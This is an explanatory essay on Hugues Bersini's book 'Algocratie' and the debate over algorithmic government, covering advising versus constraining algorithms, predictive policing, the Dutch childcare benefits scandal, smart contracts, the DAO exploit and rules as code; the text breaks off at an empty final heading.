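# Hugues Bersini's "Algocratie" and the question of handing power to algorithms

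## The book, its author and the meaning of "algocracy"

Hugues Bersini's *Algocratie* (2023) is a short French book about governing with software. Its subtitle, *allons-nous donner le pouvoir aux algorithmes?*, means "are we going to give power to algorithms?" An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that turns inputs into a result, and today software usually carries out the instructions. Bersini, a professor of computer science at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), asks whether societies should let such software run public services and enforce rules, and who should write it if they do. In a February 2023 talk on the book, he came close to a conditional yes. He argued that societies in crisis need what computing can offer, but that political institutions have to change to make full use of it and citizens should help write the code.

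De Boeck Supérieur published the book in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium. It has 149 pages, with illustrations and a preface by Gilles Babinet, a French digital entrepreneur. Libraries classify it with books on society, under subject headings for the social use of algorithms, digital culture and digital inclusion.

### Bersini's career and earlier texts

Bersini, born in 1961, has directed IRIDIA, ULB's artificial intelligence laboratory. His research covers AI, bioinformatics, software engineering, complex systems and cognitive science. He was also academic director of FARI, the AI for the Common Good Institute, which ULB runs with Brussels' Dutch-speaking university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Sezen Avci and Laura Jousset thanked him in *FARI new academic director board for 2025* for leading the institute since its foundation, and named the board that took over on 1 January 2025. So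 he held the post when the book came out, and was describing his own institute when he offered FARI as an example in the 2023 talk.

Before Bersini wrote about government, he wrote about networks (2005) and emergence (2007), the way large patterns arise from many small interactions. In 2016 he applied that interest to sociology in *Quand l'informatique réinvente la sociologie!* ("When computing reinvents sociology!"). The Académie royale de Belgique's *Catalogue des éditions 2018* (2018) states the book's claim that society as a whole is slower, more fragile, more racist and more unequal than the individuals who make it up. This premise helps to explain the later books. If decent individuals form a bad society, the fault lies in how their choices combine, and software is one way to combine them differently.

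Bersini turned to the political question in January 2017 with *Big Brother is driving you*, a 128-page essay in the Academy's pocket series, subtitled "brief reflections of an obtuse computer scientist on the society to come". The publisher's summary opens with the claim that computing alone can supply the solutions that a more complex world, with its ecological, economic and social threats, now demands. On this view, fully automatic management of public goods (*biens publics*, Bersini's term for shared services and resources such as transport, energy and security) becomes possible because information has gone digital, connections have multiplied and every object is turning into a computer.

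The summary then sketches the result. Public transport that nobody can cheat will move people at the lowest ecological cost, and sensors will keep energy use frugal. Nobody will be able to default on a contract. Predictive algorithms will prevent all crime. Under the pressure of events, people will agree to put society in the hands of a "benevolent" Big Brother. The last line turns the forecast into a question: "Mais le souhaitons-nous vraiment?" ("But do we really want it?")

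The mechanism behind these forecasts, according to the summary, is that what the law forbids will become truly impossible, and deprivation will replace punishment. Today a passenger without a ticket can jump the barrier, ride for free and risk a fine. In the society the essay describes, he would be unable to jump the barrier, so there would be no offence to punish.

"All crime" is back-cover language, and no predictive system has come near it. Bersini was partly trying to provoke. In a 2017 interview with *G Square*, the magazine of ULB's engineering school, the École polytechnique de Bruxelles, he announced a public debate on 4 May that year with Thomas Berns, a political philosopher at ULB. He said with a smile that he would needle Berns a little on whether people can entrust their fate to algorithms. His question for the debate was whether citizens would let "benevolent" algorithms reduce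 their freedom to make them optimise common goods.

Berns, who had written with Antoinette Rouvroy on what they call "algorithmic governmentality", planned to take a different approach and ask what kind of norm is at work in the statistical practices that already organise most of people's behaviour. He wrote in the programme that algorithmic government may still be partly a utopia, but that it already feeds public confidence in those practices and so gives them legitimacy. This is a sharp objection to an essay like Bersini's, because a vivid picture of a kindly future Big Brother can make today's cruder systems look acceptable, even if the author ends with a question mark. However, the objection was to the 2017 idea, six years before the book, and Bersini has since revised the essay for a second edition.

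By September 2018 Bersini was less tentative. His *La gouvernance algorithmique* (2018) is a set of slides marked "Sénat septembre 2018", with the subtitle "for the people, by the people". He begins by saying that the world has grown too complex to control and that people everywhere distrust politics. In response, he points to the opportunities of computing and proposes algorithmic restrictions of freedom that people accept and that benefit everyone. He again invokes Big Brother, this time as "soft(ware)" and benevolent. Big Brother's tasks now include public transport, energy use, predictive policing, access to education, online tax filing and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

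The slides also contain a worked example that is missing from the publisher's summary of the essay. It concerns Joynjoyn, a start-up for intermodal transport, meaning trips that combine several means of travel. Bersini describes its aim as reconciling personal interest and social harmony "dans une seule fonction coût", in a single cost function. Such a function combines everything that counts for or against a trip into one number, so that software can pick the trip with the lowest number. Some items on Bersini's slide, such as petrol, parking fees, fines, the weather and the steepness of the route, matter mostly to the traveller, while others, such as traffic jams and pollution, affect everybody.

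The software's recommendation then depends on the weights, and raising the weight on pollution can switch it from the car to the train for the same person. Engineering cannot settle how many minutes of a commuter's time a given quantity of exhaust is worth. Somebody has to choose that number, and few travellers will ever see it.

One of Bersini's slides is headed "Mass Surveillance", and he closes by asking how to reconcile the new algorithmic governance with "the old human governance". Part of his answer is to take power back from the large American platforms, which in his view concentrate talent, technology and data. He also wants digital training for politicians and citizens, fully transparent software and neutral experts inside government. He calls the subject "algorithmic governance", and the word *algocratie* does not appear in the slides.

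Bersini presented the book at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P) in Morocco on 22 February 2023. According to Samia Erraji's summary of the 46-minute talk for the university, he divided algorithms into those that advise people and those that constrain them. He gave GPS navigation, Netflix recommendations, banks' assessments of customers and the management of COVID-19 vaccination as examples of areas that algorithms already shape. He also proposed Citicode, a project to involve citizens in designing and writing algorithms. In the summary of the 2017 essay, citizens had only to accept Big Brother, but the 2018 slides already included them among the programmers.

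Searches found no signed review of the book and no press interview about it. Babinet's preface and Erraji's summary are not independent assessments, since prefaces are written by invitation and the summary comes from the talk's host. Erraji credits the talk with "a comprehensive perspective" and raises no objection.

### The word "algocracy"

The sociologist A. Aneesh, not Bersini, coined the term "algocracy". Rustam Tagiew (2020), in *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like*, dates it to 2006, the year of Aneesh's book *Virtual Migration*, but Aneesh was already writing about "algocratic" governance in *Technologically Coded Authority* (2002), while he taught at Stanford. According to an abstract on the P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies* page, he distinguished algocracy, which runs an organisation through code, from bureaucracy, which does so through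 the offices people hold, and from "panoptic" governance, which does so through surveillance.

Aneesh was writing about work rather than the state. In *Global Labor* (2009) he studied people in India who worked online on projects for corporations in the United States. He asked how the work got done in an orderly way when no manager could exercise direct bureaucratic control across continents, and concluded that the software through which the work passes organises it. This time he compared algocracy with bureaucracy, which runs on legal-rational rules, and with the market, which runs on prices. For example, a clerk in a bureaucracy who is required to fill in every field of a form can break the rule and face a supervisor. If the software will not submit the form until every field is full, nobody needs to give an order or check up on the clerk.

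The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), moved the word from the workplace to government. He asks whether bureaucratic, legislative and legal decisions remain legitimate as they rely more on algorithms. He sets aside the usual worries about privacy and data protection, so better data law would not solve the problem he raises. He connects algocracy with epistocracy, the political philosophers' term for rule by those who know most. He thinks that resisting algocracy would be morally undesirable and that accommodating it satisfactorily is difficult. He concludes, somewhat pessimistically, that societies may be giving up human control and comprehension for a system with instrumental and procedural virtues. In a talk on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he defined algocracy more plainly as "rule by algorithm".

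Scholars have never agreed on one name for algocracy. Tagiew lists "algorithmic regulation", "government by algorithm" and "algorithmic governance" among the competing terms. He distinguishes them all from e-government, which only makes communication between offices and citizens more efficient. Filing a tax return online for an official to assess is e-government; it becomes algocracy when software makes the decision instead of the official. The practice is older than these terms. Chile tried to coordinate its economy by computer through Project Cybersyn from 1971 to 1973, and tax offices have used rule-based systems for decades.

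A workable definition of algocracy is government in which software makes or enforces a large share of public decisions. "Large" has no agreed threshold, so a country can be more or less of an algocracy. Tagiew sees algocracy as something that can be added to a democracy or a dictatorship, rather than as a third basic form of government.

Two other French books use the word in their titles, and both authors treat algocracy as something to resist. Arthur Grimonpont (2022), in *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes*, writes about the private platforms that organise social and political life. Vincent Magos, in *Résister à l'algocratie*, writes about care and education work. Bersini instead asks on what terms the public could use algorithms.

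### Power that people give and power that a machine takes

"Handing power to algorithms" can mean two different things. A parliament, ministry or company may decide that software will do something a person used to do, in which case people delegate the power and can in principle withdraw it. Or an AI system with aims of its own may take control that nobody granted. Preventing such a takeover is a technical problem, while delegation raises a political problem that would remain even if every program did exactly what its programmers intended.

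The title of Bersini's book uses the verb *donner* (to give), while the title of the UM6P talk, "les algorithmes vont-ils prendre le pouvoir?", uses *prendre* (to take). The examples in Erraji's summary are all cases of delegation, not the machine revolt that the talk's title suggests. A bank chooses to let software assess its customers, and a health authority chooses to let it manage vaccinations.

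Neither that summary nor the 2018 slides record any view of Bersini's on algorithms seizing power. The slides list "superintelligent" computing first among the opportunities, and the threats he names there are environmental, economic and social. In the 2017 interview he observed that machines now learn by themselves, and the danger he pointed to was the disappearance of jobs.

Tagiew argues more openly for concentrating on delegation. He says that algorithms are not living beings and have no preferences or goals except those that human engineers introduce. He leaves artificial general intelligence out of his study. His argument suits software whose rules a programmer wrote line by line, but it is weaker for a model trained on data, because the engineers do not choose each behaviour the model learns.

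The next step in his argument holds despite that weakness. Only a small group will be able to build and maintain the algorithms, so a society that delegates decisions to software also delegates them to that group, or to whoever pays it. Tagiew leaves open whether engineers would displace the economic elite, take its orders or merge with it. Bersini's wish to have citizens write code is a response to this difficulty.

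Delegation can also go wrong without any seizure of power. Suppose an agency lets software decide who receives a benefit, and ten years later the officials who understood the old rules have retired. The minister can still legally switch the system off, but she has no one who could do its work and perhaps no one who can explain its decisions, so the power has become very hard to take back. Danaher's worry about lost control and comprehension applies here, even if a good team designed the system.

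Tagiew cites a 2019 poll by Spain's IE University in which only 25% of European citizens favoured letting algorithms run their countries. Approval was highest in the Netherlands, at 45%, yet the Dutch public protested that same year against SyRI, an algorithm for predicting welfare fraud. The poll is seven years old and a poor guide to opinion now, but the Dutch case suggests that people can like the idea of algorithmic government and still object when a particular system is used to judge them.

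## Algorithms that advise and algorithms that constrain

Bersini's 2023 talk describes two kinds of algorithm, those that advise and those that constrain. An advising algorithm recommends an action to someone, such as a driver, who is free to ignore it. A constraining algorithm makes an action impossible, compulsory or conditional, whatever the person wants. Someone locked out by software, for example, needs to find an official with the power to let him in.

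Erraji's summary does not classify the talk's four examples as advice or constraint. GPS navigation is the clearest case of advice, since a driver who ignores the arrow gets a new route. Netflix recommendations also advise, although a viewer is unlikely to search for a film she has never seen listed. Managing COVID-19 vaccination could involve both. A text reminding someone to book a second dose is advice, while a booking page that opens only to people over 65 is a constraint.

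Bank assessments are harder to classify as advice or constraint because two people are involved. Suppose software gives a loan applicant a low score and recommends refusal. The clerk may overrule it, so for her the score is advice, but the applicant can't. If the clerk follows the score every time, she gives him the same refusal a fully automatic system would have.

In an interview with Hourdeaux (2015), *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prédiction mais d'intervention »*, the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, Berns's co-author, said that some algorithms only raise an alert, some recommend, and some come close to replacing the human decision. Many real systems, she added, mix these. Her example was software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. She said an officer who grants parole against its recommendation takes an enormous personal risk, and concluded that the recommendation's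 force comes from the social, legal and hierarchical conditions around the officer, not from the technology. Rouvroy (2020) went further in *Tenons-nous encore à décider, à gouverner ?*, arguing that the recommendation becomes a substitute for the decision even where everyone insists that a human stays in charge.

The officer also faces more pressure to keep prisoners than to release them. Everybody can see her mistake if she releases a prisoner who then commits a crime, but nobody will ever find out if she keeps a harmless man in prison.

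How free an official is to overrule the software depends not only on whether she is allowed to, but also on whether she has the time, whether she must write a justification, and who takes the blame. Counting how often she overrules it is not enough to measure this freedom, because she might follow the advice 99 times out of 100 simply because it is good. In *Autorité des machines et entreprise de soi*, Constantinidis quotes Dominique Grégoire, data protection officer at the Walloon employment service Forem, who similarly asks whether the person who has to decide is really free to do so. The EU's Court of Justice took account of this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

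### From recommending a tram to refusing a car

Joynjoyn, the travel planner in Bersini's 2018 slides, is an advising algorithm, and a small example shows what would change if it became a constraining one. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the planner counts only time and emissions:

cost = minutes + w × kg of CO2

The weight w is the number of minutes the planner treats as equal to one kilogram of CO2. The car takes 20 minutes and emits 3 kg, while the tram takes 30 minutes and emits 0.5 kg.

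| w | Cost by car | Cost by tram | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 31 | Car |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | Tie |
| 6 | 38 | 33 | Tram |

The tram takes ten minutes longer and saves 2.5 kg, so the recommendation changes to the tram once a kilogram is worth more than four minutes. This does not quite reconcile personal interest with social harmony, as Bersini hoped to do, because w only sets an exchange rate between the two. A traveller who cares only about time still saves ten minutes by driving, whatever w is. Choosing w is a political decision, of the kind a parliament makes when it sets a fuel tax.

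While the planner only recommends, a badly chosen w does limited harm, because someone in a hurry can see the tram at the top of the list and drive anyway. If the city connects the planner to the gates of the central car parks, and a gate stays shut whenever the planner ranks the tram first, the weight has the force of law. Raising it from 3.9 to 4.1 would close the gate to everyone making that trip.

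Gaps in the planner's data also matter more when it constrains people than when it advises them. A woman with a broken leg might need 60 minutes by tram. At w = 6 her true costs are 63 by tram and 38 by car, but the planner has no data on her injury and calculates 33 for the tram. If it only advises her, she corrects the mistake by driving. If it controls the gate, she can park only if a programmer has foreseen her case and the city knows about her injury. A constraining system therefore needs either an official who can open the gate or more exceptions and more personal data to apply them.

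A milder constraint would be to open the gate to any driver who pays for the extra emissions. But the charge might force poor commuters to take the tram, when rich ones would hardly notice it.

### The argument from urgency

Bersini's case for constraint appears in the publisher's summary of Bersini's earlier essay and in the 2018 slides. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Ecological, economic and social threats are urgent.
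2. The world has grown too complex for present politics to control.
3. Software can manage public goods such as transport, energy and security better.
4. People will therefore accept algorithmic limits on their freedom that benefit everyone.

The argument so far supports using software, but using it to constrain people can be justified only if advice will not be enough. The travel planner is an example of why that might be true. Advice works when the best choice for the traveller is also the best for the city, but it fails when a driver can save ten minutes at everyone else's expense. That is a good reason for some kind of constraint, though not necessarily one imposed by software, since fuel taxes and speed limits also constrain drivers.

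Urgency justifies fewer algorithmic restrictions than it appears to. Bersini's forecast covers climate change, which is urgent, but also fare-dodging, which is not, and each restriction needs its own emergency to justify it. Gates and sensors also tend to outlast the crisis that prompted them, so anyone who defends them on grounds of urgency should say when they will be switched off.

Rouvroy replies to the premise about complexity by saying that politicians use data to avoid deciding. She told Hourdeaux that deciding means settling a matter under uncertainty, which is different from following a recommendation. The planner illustrates her worry, since it makes a commute manageable by reducing it to minutes and kilograms and hides the disputed part in w. Bersini's answer, in the 2018 slides, is that elected representatives should work on public software with experts and citizens to handle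 ideological conflicts. They could choose w openly if they knew about it. Rouvroy accepts that people can demand to know what an algorithm maximises, even when they cannot trace how it reaches each result.

The claim that software manages things better is strongest when it isn't managing people. Bersini's slides present smart grids, electricity networks that use data to match supply and demand, as combining personal comfort with environmental responsibility. Even Rouvroy said in 2020 that it would be stupid to do without algorithms' detailed analysis of climate data.

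Rouvroy is much more sceptical when the data describe human lives. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde* (2016), she gives the example of Street Bump, a Boston app that used residents' phones to locate potholes. The app improved the service for residents with smartphones, but poor neighbourhoods had fewer smartphones and so got fewer repairs. She argues more broadly that algorithms optimise the existing state of affairs, however unfair, because the data don't record the conditions that produced them.

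The obvious remedy for missing data is to collect more, which leads to mass surveillance. A sensor that limits a household's energy use also records when somebody is at home. Constantinidis reports that Belgian authorities already use consumption data to detect benefit claimants who give a false address. Bersini's proposals for open data and for curbing the American platforms would change who holds the data, but would not reduce the amount that a fully automated transport or energy system has to collect.

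The claim that people will accept all this is a forecast. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that they ought to, because frightened people accept a great deal. Berns (2013) adds in *Rendre la révolte impossible* that people mostly abandon their data without ever consenting to give it. Organisations collect it by default, before anyone has decided what it is for, so people have no definite request to refuse. Bersini at least ends his essay by asking whether we want such a society, while in his 2018 slides he already describes the restrictions as accepted.

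### Prevention in place of punishment

In the society Bersini's essay describes, nobody can board without a ticket, so there is no offence to punish. There is also no inspector, and no court to hear a passenger's excuse.

One advantage of this is that nobody ends up with a criminal record over an unpaid fare. Another is that a gate that checks only tickets cannot single out passengers by skin colour, as an inspector can. But it would be a major change. Bersini includes fines among the travel costs he lists for Joynjoyn, so in the 2018 planner illegal parking was still something a driver could do and pay for. In the society the essay describes, fines would disappear from that list.

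An algorithm that constrains people also removes the chance to be right in breaking a rule. A man running from an attacker may have good reason to jump a ticket barrier, and a court can accept that reason afterwards. Berns argues that this possibility is part of what makes a rule a law. Legislators debate legal rules in public and publish them in advance, and a person who breaks one gets a fair trial, where the argument about the rule continues. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat on a segregated Montgomery bus in 1955 because only a driver and the police enforced the rule. If the seats had unlocked only for passengers of the permitted colour, she could not have refused, and her arrest and the boycott that followed would not have happened.

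Berns's argument is about statistical norms, which an organisation derives from people's behaviour and revises as that behaviour changes. He says nobody can disobey such a norm, because any deviation updates it. His argument fits a personalised news feed better than a ticket barrier, because the rule behind the barrier is easy to state and a city council can repeal it, even if no passenger can break it.

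Predictive policing lacks that safeguard. A ticket barrier blocks an act and treats everyone without a ticket alike, whereas a crime-prediction system singles out a person or neighbourhood before any act, and that person may have broken no rule. Bersini's slide on the "extraordinary predictive power" of algorithms shows a recurrent neural network, a model trained on data that processes a sequence step by step, computing recommendation scores. A bad film recommendation wastes a viewer's evening, but an innocent person may lose their freedom if the police act on the wrong name.

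False alarms can also outnumber correct predictions when the crime is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a city of one million will commit a serious crime next year, and that a system identifies 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would correctly flag 950 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent.

Rouvroy's criticism does not depend on the error rate. She calls the method pre-emption, which she defines as making something that is merely possible either certain or impossible. In her 2016 text she writes that pre-emption eliminates disobedience, judgement and sanction, and makes norms impossible to detect or dispute. Bersini's essay describes something very similar, but he sees a society that no longer needs to punish, while she sees a different way of governing, in which those in power no longer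 have to state and defend a rule. One of her examples is insurance. Insurers used to spread the cost of misfortune across everyone who paid in, but an insurer with enough data can charge a sick person or a battered woman in advance for the harm it expects them to suffer.

She also told Hourdeaux that if the police stop a suspected terrorist early enough, nobody will ever know whether he would have acted. That is correct for terrorism, but she goes too far when she adds that the reliability of the prediction hardly matters. It matters a great deal to the person on the list, and in some fields officials can measure it. For example, a tax office that predicts fraud can audit a random sample of claims alongside the flagged ones and compare the results.

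### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

According to Constantinidis, the Dutch tax administration gave people a fraud-risk score based on an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm reproduced institutional prejudices that associated fraud with foreign origin and low income, and thousands of people fell heavily into debt. This also happened because officials made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small errors or missing documents, and the courts allowed it for years.

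By the end of 2025 the compensation agency had assessed all the applications it had received, more than 69,000, according to a February 2026 government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Each parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. Not all applicants were victims, but the affair also harmed people other than the parents who applied. Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible, devotes a chapter of her progress report to schemes for these people, who include children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

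The repair is still unfinished. The government had planned to make an offer by the end of 2027 to every parent entitled to further damages. In October 2026 it wrote in *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), a letter on the site 1848.nl, that this target was at risk. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), then asked the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* about a judgment, published on 25 November, in which the Hague district court held the State liable for harm suffered by the children of an affected parent.

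A risk score of this kind is formally advisory, like the bank's credit score. Officials use it to decide whom to check, but the parents cannot ignore the result. Having a human make the final decision did not protect them. A preventive system of the kind Bersini's essay describes would have spared families the debts by blocking suspicious claims at the outset. But it could also have left them with no repayment demand to take to a lawyer, and the pattern might have taken longer to emerge.

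In his 2018 slides, Bersini proposed fully transparent software, which would have helped outsiders find any suspect criterion that a programmer had written into the rules. It would help less with a learned model, where the prejudice can come from the training data. Rouvroy objects to the usual calls for transparency because, she argues, the problem is in the data before it is in the code. In 2015 she proposed a legal remedy for hiring software. If a rejected candidate from a minority suspects discrimination, the company should have to prove its choice was objective. A similar rule for benefits would have required the tax office to justify its suspicion before asking parents for their receipts.

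## Blockchain and rules that execute themselves

Bersini expected financial and other contracts on which nobody could default, according to the publisher's summary of his earlier essay. By September 2018 he was suggesting blockchain as the technology for them. One of his slides, headed "Le génie dans la blockchain" ("the genius in the blockchain"), credits it with three qualities: it is distributed and needs no intermediary, it is incorruptible and invulnerable, and it is transparent and collaborative.

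### How a blockchain records an entry

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, built so that past entries are very hard to alter. Suppose Karim wants to send Léa 10 units of a digital currency. The payment enters the record in four steps:

1. Karim's software signs the payment with a secret key and sends it to the computers in the network, called nodes.
2. Each node checks that the signature matches Karim's account and that the account still holds the money.
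3. One node gathers valid payments into a block and adds a fingerprint of the previous block.
4. The other nodes check the new block and add it to their own copies.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a block's contents. Changing a single comma in the block produces a completely different hash. If H is the function that computes it, then

hash of block 3 = H(hash of block 2, entries in block 3)

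The hash of block 3 therefore depends on everything in blocks 1 and 2. If someone alters an old payment in block 1, its hash changes, block 2 no longer matches it, and any node can detect the mismatch.

The nodes have to agree on the order of events, which copies alone do not settle. Karim could send his last 10 units to Léa and then send the same 10 to Marc a moment later. Some nodes would receive Léa's payment first and others Marc's, and each payment is valid on its own. A bank would decide which payment counts on its own computer. In Bitcoin, which launched in 2009 as the first blockchain, nodes compete to solve a computational puzzle for the right to add a block, and everyone builds on the chain that took the most computation. Ethereum, the best-known network for smart contracts, now picks who adds each block from participants who have put down a deposit, which they can lose if they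 cheat.

De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, simplify when they write that the record can change only if more than 50% of the nodes approve. If every node had one vote, one person could set up a million nodes and outvote everyone else, so influence depends on computing power in Bitcoin and on deposits in Ethereum. Anyone who controls most of Bitcoin's computing power can still rewrite recent entries. A blockchain is therefore "incorruptible" only in the sense that corrupting it is too expensive, and small networks cost much less to corrupt than large ones.

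### Programs that run on the record

The self-executing agreements on Bersini's 2018 list are called smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain and acts once its conditions are met. Nick Szabo described the idea in the 1990s, and De Filippi and Hassan count the vending machine as an early example, since it takes a coin and releases a drink without a shopkeeper. On Ethereum, a developer puts the program into a block, and users trigger it by sending it a signed transaction. Every node then runs the program on the same inputs and records the same result. The program can hold money and pay it out, even if one party has since changed its mind.

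The program cannot look up a train's arrival time on a website, because every node has to reach the same result and two nodes checking a second apart might get different answers. A person, company or sensor, which developers call an oracle, has to write the arrival time into the blockchain first.

A smart contract can also pay out only the money it controls, which is a serious problem for the forecast that nobody will default. A lender can write a contract that takes 500 euros from a borrower's account every month. This can stop a borrower who has the money from refusing to pay, but if the account is empty, the contract takes nothing and the borrower defaults. To rule this out, the borrower would have to lock up the money, or something worth as much, in advance, and the people who most need credit can't do that.

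### A refund for a late train

A hypothetical case helps test Bersini's three qualities. A railway sells a 40-euro ticket with a smart contract that refunds 25% of the price if the train arrives at least 60 minutes late. A sensor at the station acts as the oracle.

| True delay | Sensor reading | Refund | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 euros | Yes |
| 58 minutes | 58 minutes | Nothing | Yes |
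| 58 minutes | 61 minutes | 10 euros | No |
| 61 minutes | 58 minutes | Nothing | No |

If the train is 60 minutes late, the passenger gets 10 euros without filing a claim that could get lost. This helps, because many people would not fill in a form for 10 euros. But she still depends on intermediaries. One is whoever runs the sensor, and if that is the railway, it saves money whenever the sensor records a delay of 58 minutes. Another is the bank or company that issues digital tokens worth one euro, because a public blockchain can guarantee payments only in its own currency. The railway also has to lock up 6,000 euros before a train with 600 passengers leaves, in case it arrives late.

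The second quality protects the passenger against a dishonest railway, which cannot quietly raise the threshold from 60 minutes to 90 after a week of delays. However, the blockchain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the sensor records a delay of 61 minutes when the train was 58 minutes late, the contract pays when it shouldn't, and every node stores the false reading. The railway can add a correction later, but the false reading stays in the record.

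Transparency lets a passenger who can read code check the threshold before she buys the ticket, but it can also reduce her privacy. Although accounts on a public blockchain carry no names, if each refund identifies the train, anyone who learns which account is hers can see some of the journeys she made.

The blockchain is not to blame when a passenger who arrives 58 minutes late gets nothing, since a paper rule would have the same threshold. But a programmer has to decide in advance what "arrives" means, probably without noticing that this is a legal question. The EU's Court of Justice faced it in 2014 over a Germanwings flight that touched down 2 hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position 3 hours and 3 minutes late. Compensation was due for delays of three hours or more. The court ruled that a flight arrives when the first door opens, so the passenger won.

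Exceptions are harder still to write into code. EU law gives rail passengers 25% of the fare once a delay reaches 60 minutes, but since 2023 railways have not had to pay when, for example, extreme weather causes a delay they could not avoid despite taking proper care. A weather service could act as an oracle for the storm, but no sensor can measure whether the railway took proper care. That is the kind of question a judge decides after hearing both sides.

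The parties can still go to court after the contract has run, but automatic payment changes who has to sue. Normally the passenger must sue the railway. With the smart contract, the railway would have to sue 600 passengers for 10 euros each, which it almost certainly won't do, so the arrangement favours the weaker party. But a smart contract that locked a tenant out of her flat the day her rent was late would favour the landlord, because she would have to find a lawyer after already losing access to her home.

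Automatic refunds do not need a blockchain. The British train operator c2c began refunding smartcard holders automatically in 2016 without one. The insurer AXA used a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain to trigger payments for Fizzy, a flight-delay policy it sold from 2017 to 2019 and dropped for lack of demand.

### The DAO

The refund contract could also contain a bug. Suppose it sends the 10 euros before marking the ticket as refunded. On Ethereum, the recipient can be another program, which can request the refund again as soon as the money arrives. The ticket isn't yet marked as refunded, so the contract pays another 10 euros, and this can repeat until the contract is nearly empty. Swapping the two instructions fixes the bug, but the developer has to notice it before putting the contract on the blockchain.

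In June 2016 an attacker exploited a bug of this kind in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum smart contracts and had raised about $150 million. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. The code was public, so any investor could have found the bug, but publishing the code helped the attacker just as much.

A waiting period in the code kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, while Ethereum's users argued about what to do. Some held that the code was the whole agreement, so the attacker had broken no rule. Most disagreed, and on 20 July they switched to a new version of the Ethereum software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could get it back. A minority refused and kept the old record going as a separate network, Ethereum Classic.

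"Incorruptible and invulnerable" describes these events poorly, because the contract had a flaw and the outcome could be reversed once enough people wanted to reverse it. Baronchelli (2021), in *Collective intelligence and the blockchain*, describes each blockchain as a community and a social experiment built around social consensus, which fits the rescue much better. The investors were also lucky that the theft was large enough for people across the network to care, since they would not rewrite Ethereum's software over a 10-euro refund.

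Developers can make repairs easier by giving someone the power to replace a contract's code. But users then have to trust that person, which reintroduces an intermediary.

### Bersini's optimism and its critics

De Filippi, a researcher at France's CNRS, and Hassan, of the Complutense University of Madrid, agree with Bersini that code can enforce a rule before anyone breaks it. They are much more worried about how the rule is translated into code. Legal language is flexible enough to cover cases nobody foresaw, while a program needs exact categories in advance. De Filippi and Hassan point out that translating one into the other gives software engineers the power to build their own interpretation of the law into the system.

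Their main example is digital rights management (DRM), the software locks on music, films and e-books. Copyright law often allows people to copy part of a work for teaching or parody, but the locks block lawful and pirated copies alike because they cannot distinguish between them. De Filippi and Hassan also expect code to influence law, with legislators starting to write laws in the rigid form that machines can process.

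Szabo wanted to remove ambiguity from contracts, while De Filippi and Hassan think the law needs it to treat each case properly. Whether ambiguity is a defect depends on the rule. Nobody benefits from vagueness about whether a refund is 25% or 30%, but a rule that an unemployed person must make "reasonable" efforts to find work would be cruel without some flexibility.

Machine learning might solve this problem, because a learned model can adapt to cases that no programmer listed. Hassan and De Filippi (2017) take this possibility seriously in *La gouvernance algorithmique en expansion*, but warn that rules which change with the data and each person's profile could undermine equality before the law. For example, a learned model might refund one passenger at 58 minutes and refuse the next without either knowing why.

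De Filippi and Hassan also weaken the case for blockchain in particular by arguing that its "trustless" design, which lets strangers deal with each other without a trusted third party, has little to do with enforcing rules. Any software can enforce rules. Blockchain also removes the third party, but in a public service that party is usually the state, which citizens can vote out or take to court. Blockchain makes more sense where people have good reason to fear that officials will falsify a land register, or where several institutions need a common record and none will let another keep it.

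### Rules as code

Governments can automate a legal text without a blockchain. In an approach called rules as code, they write laws or regulations in a form that a computer can execute, alongside or in place of the legal text. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* proposes that governments publish this version officially. Agencies and companies already translate laws into software whenever they build a digital service, as Interoperable Europe's *Rules as Code* (2025) observes, but separate teams interpret the same rule differently. With an official version, every railway and every refund app could use the same definition of "arrives". If the definition were wrong, the legislator could correct it without needing thousands of computers to accept the change.

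Brussels has been studying the approach through SimpLex, a pilot project led by the ULB law professor Gregory Lewkowicz. According to FARI's *SimpLex* (2022), one of the project's three pillars is to introduce rules as code to the regional administration, to simplify how officials draft laws and save enforcement costs. The region had more basic problems to solve first. According to Dalla Giovanna's *SimpLex or Administrative Simplification in the Digital Age*, Brussels had no legal database of its own, and documentalists preparing a file for members of parliament used 44 filters in one search tool to make sure they missed nothing.

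The project team therefore began by collecting the texts and converting them to a standard format that marks each title, article and paragraph. They then built tests to measure how complicated the wording is, and retrained a language model to check whether a text respects principles such as "once only", which forbids the administration from asking people for information it already has. The third step, which includes translating the texts into executable code, for example in Python, was still under way when Dalla Giovanna wrote.

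She is cautious about that step. Automatic application suits some fields, such as banking, where programmers already turn rules into software. But she warns that code can lose the nuance of language and fix a rule in place, and that terms such as "necessary", "reasonable" and "good faith" cannot be translated into code. An agency could now use a language model to assess what is "reasonable", but relying on a learned model would bring the problems Hassan and De Filippi describe.

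Dalla Giovanna sees a more modest use for the coded version, as a way to measure how complicated a rule is. If a simple-looking housing grant takes 40 nested conditions to program, the legislator can discover this before anyone applies. Used this way, the code constrains nobody, and a mistake in it wastes only an afternoon of a civil servant's time.

### Blockchain in government in 2025 and 2026

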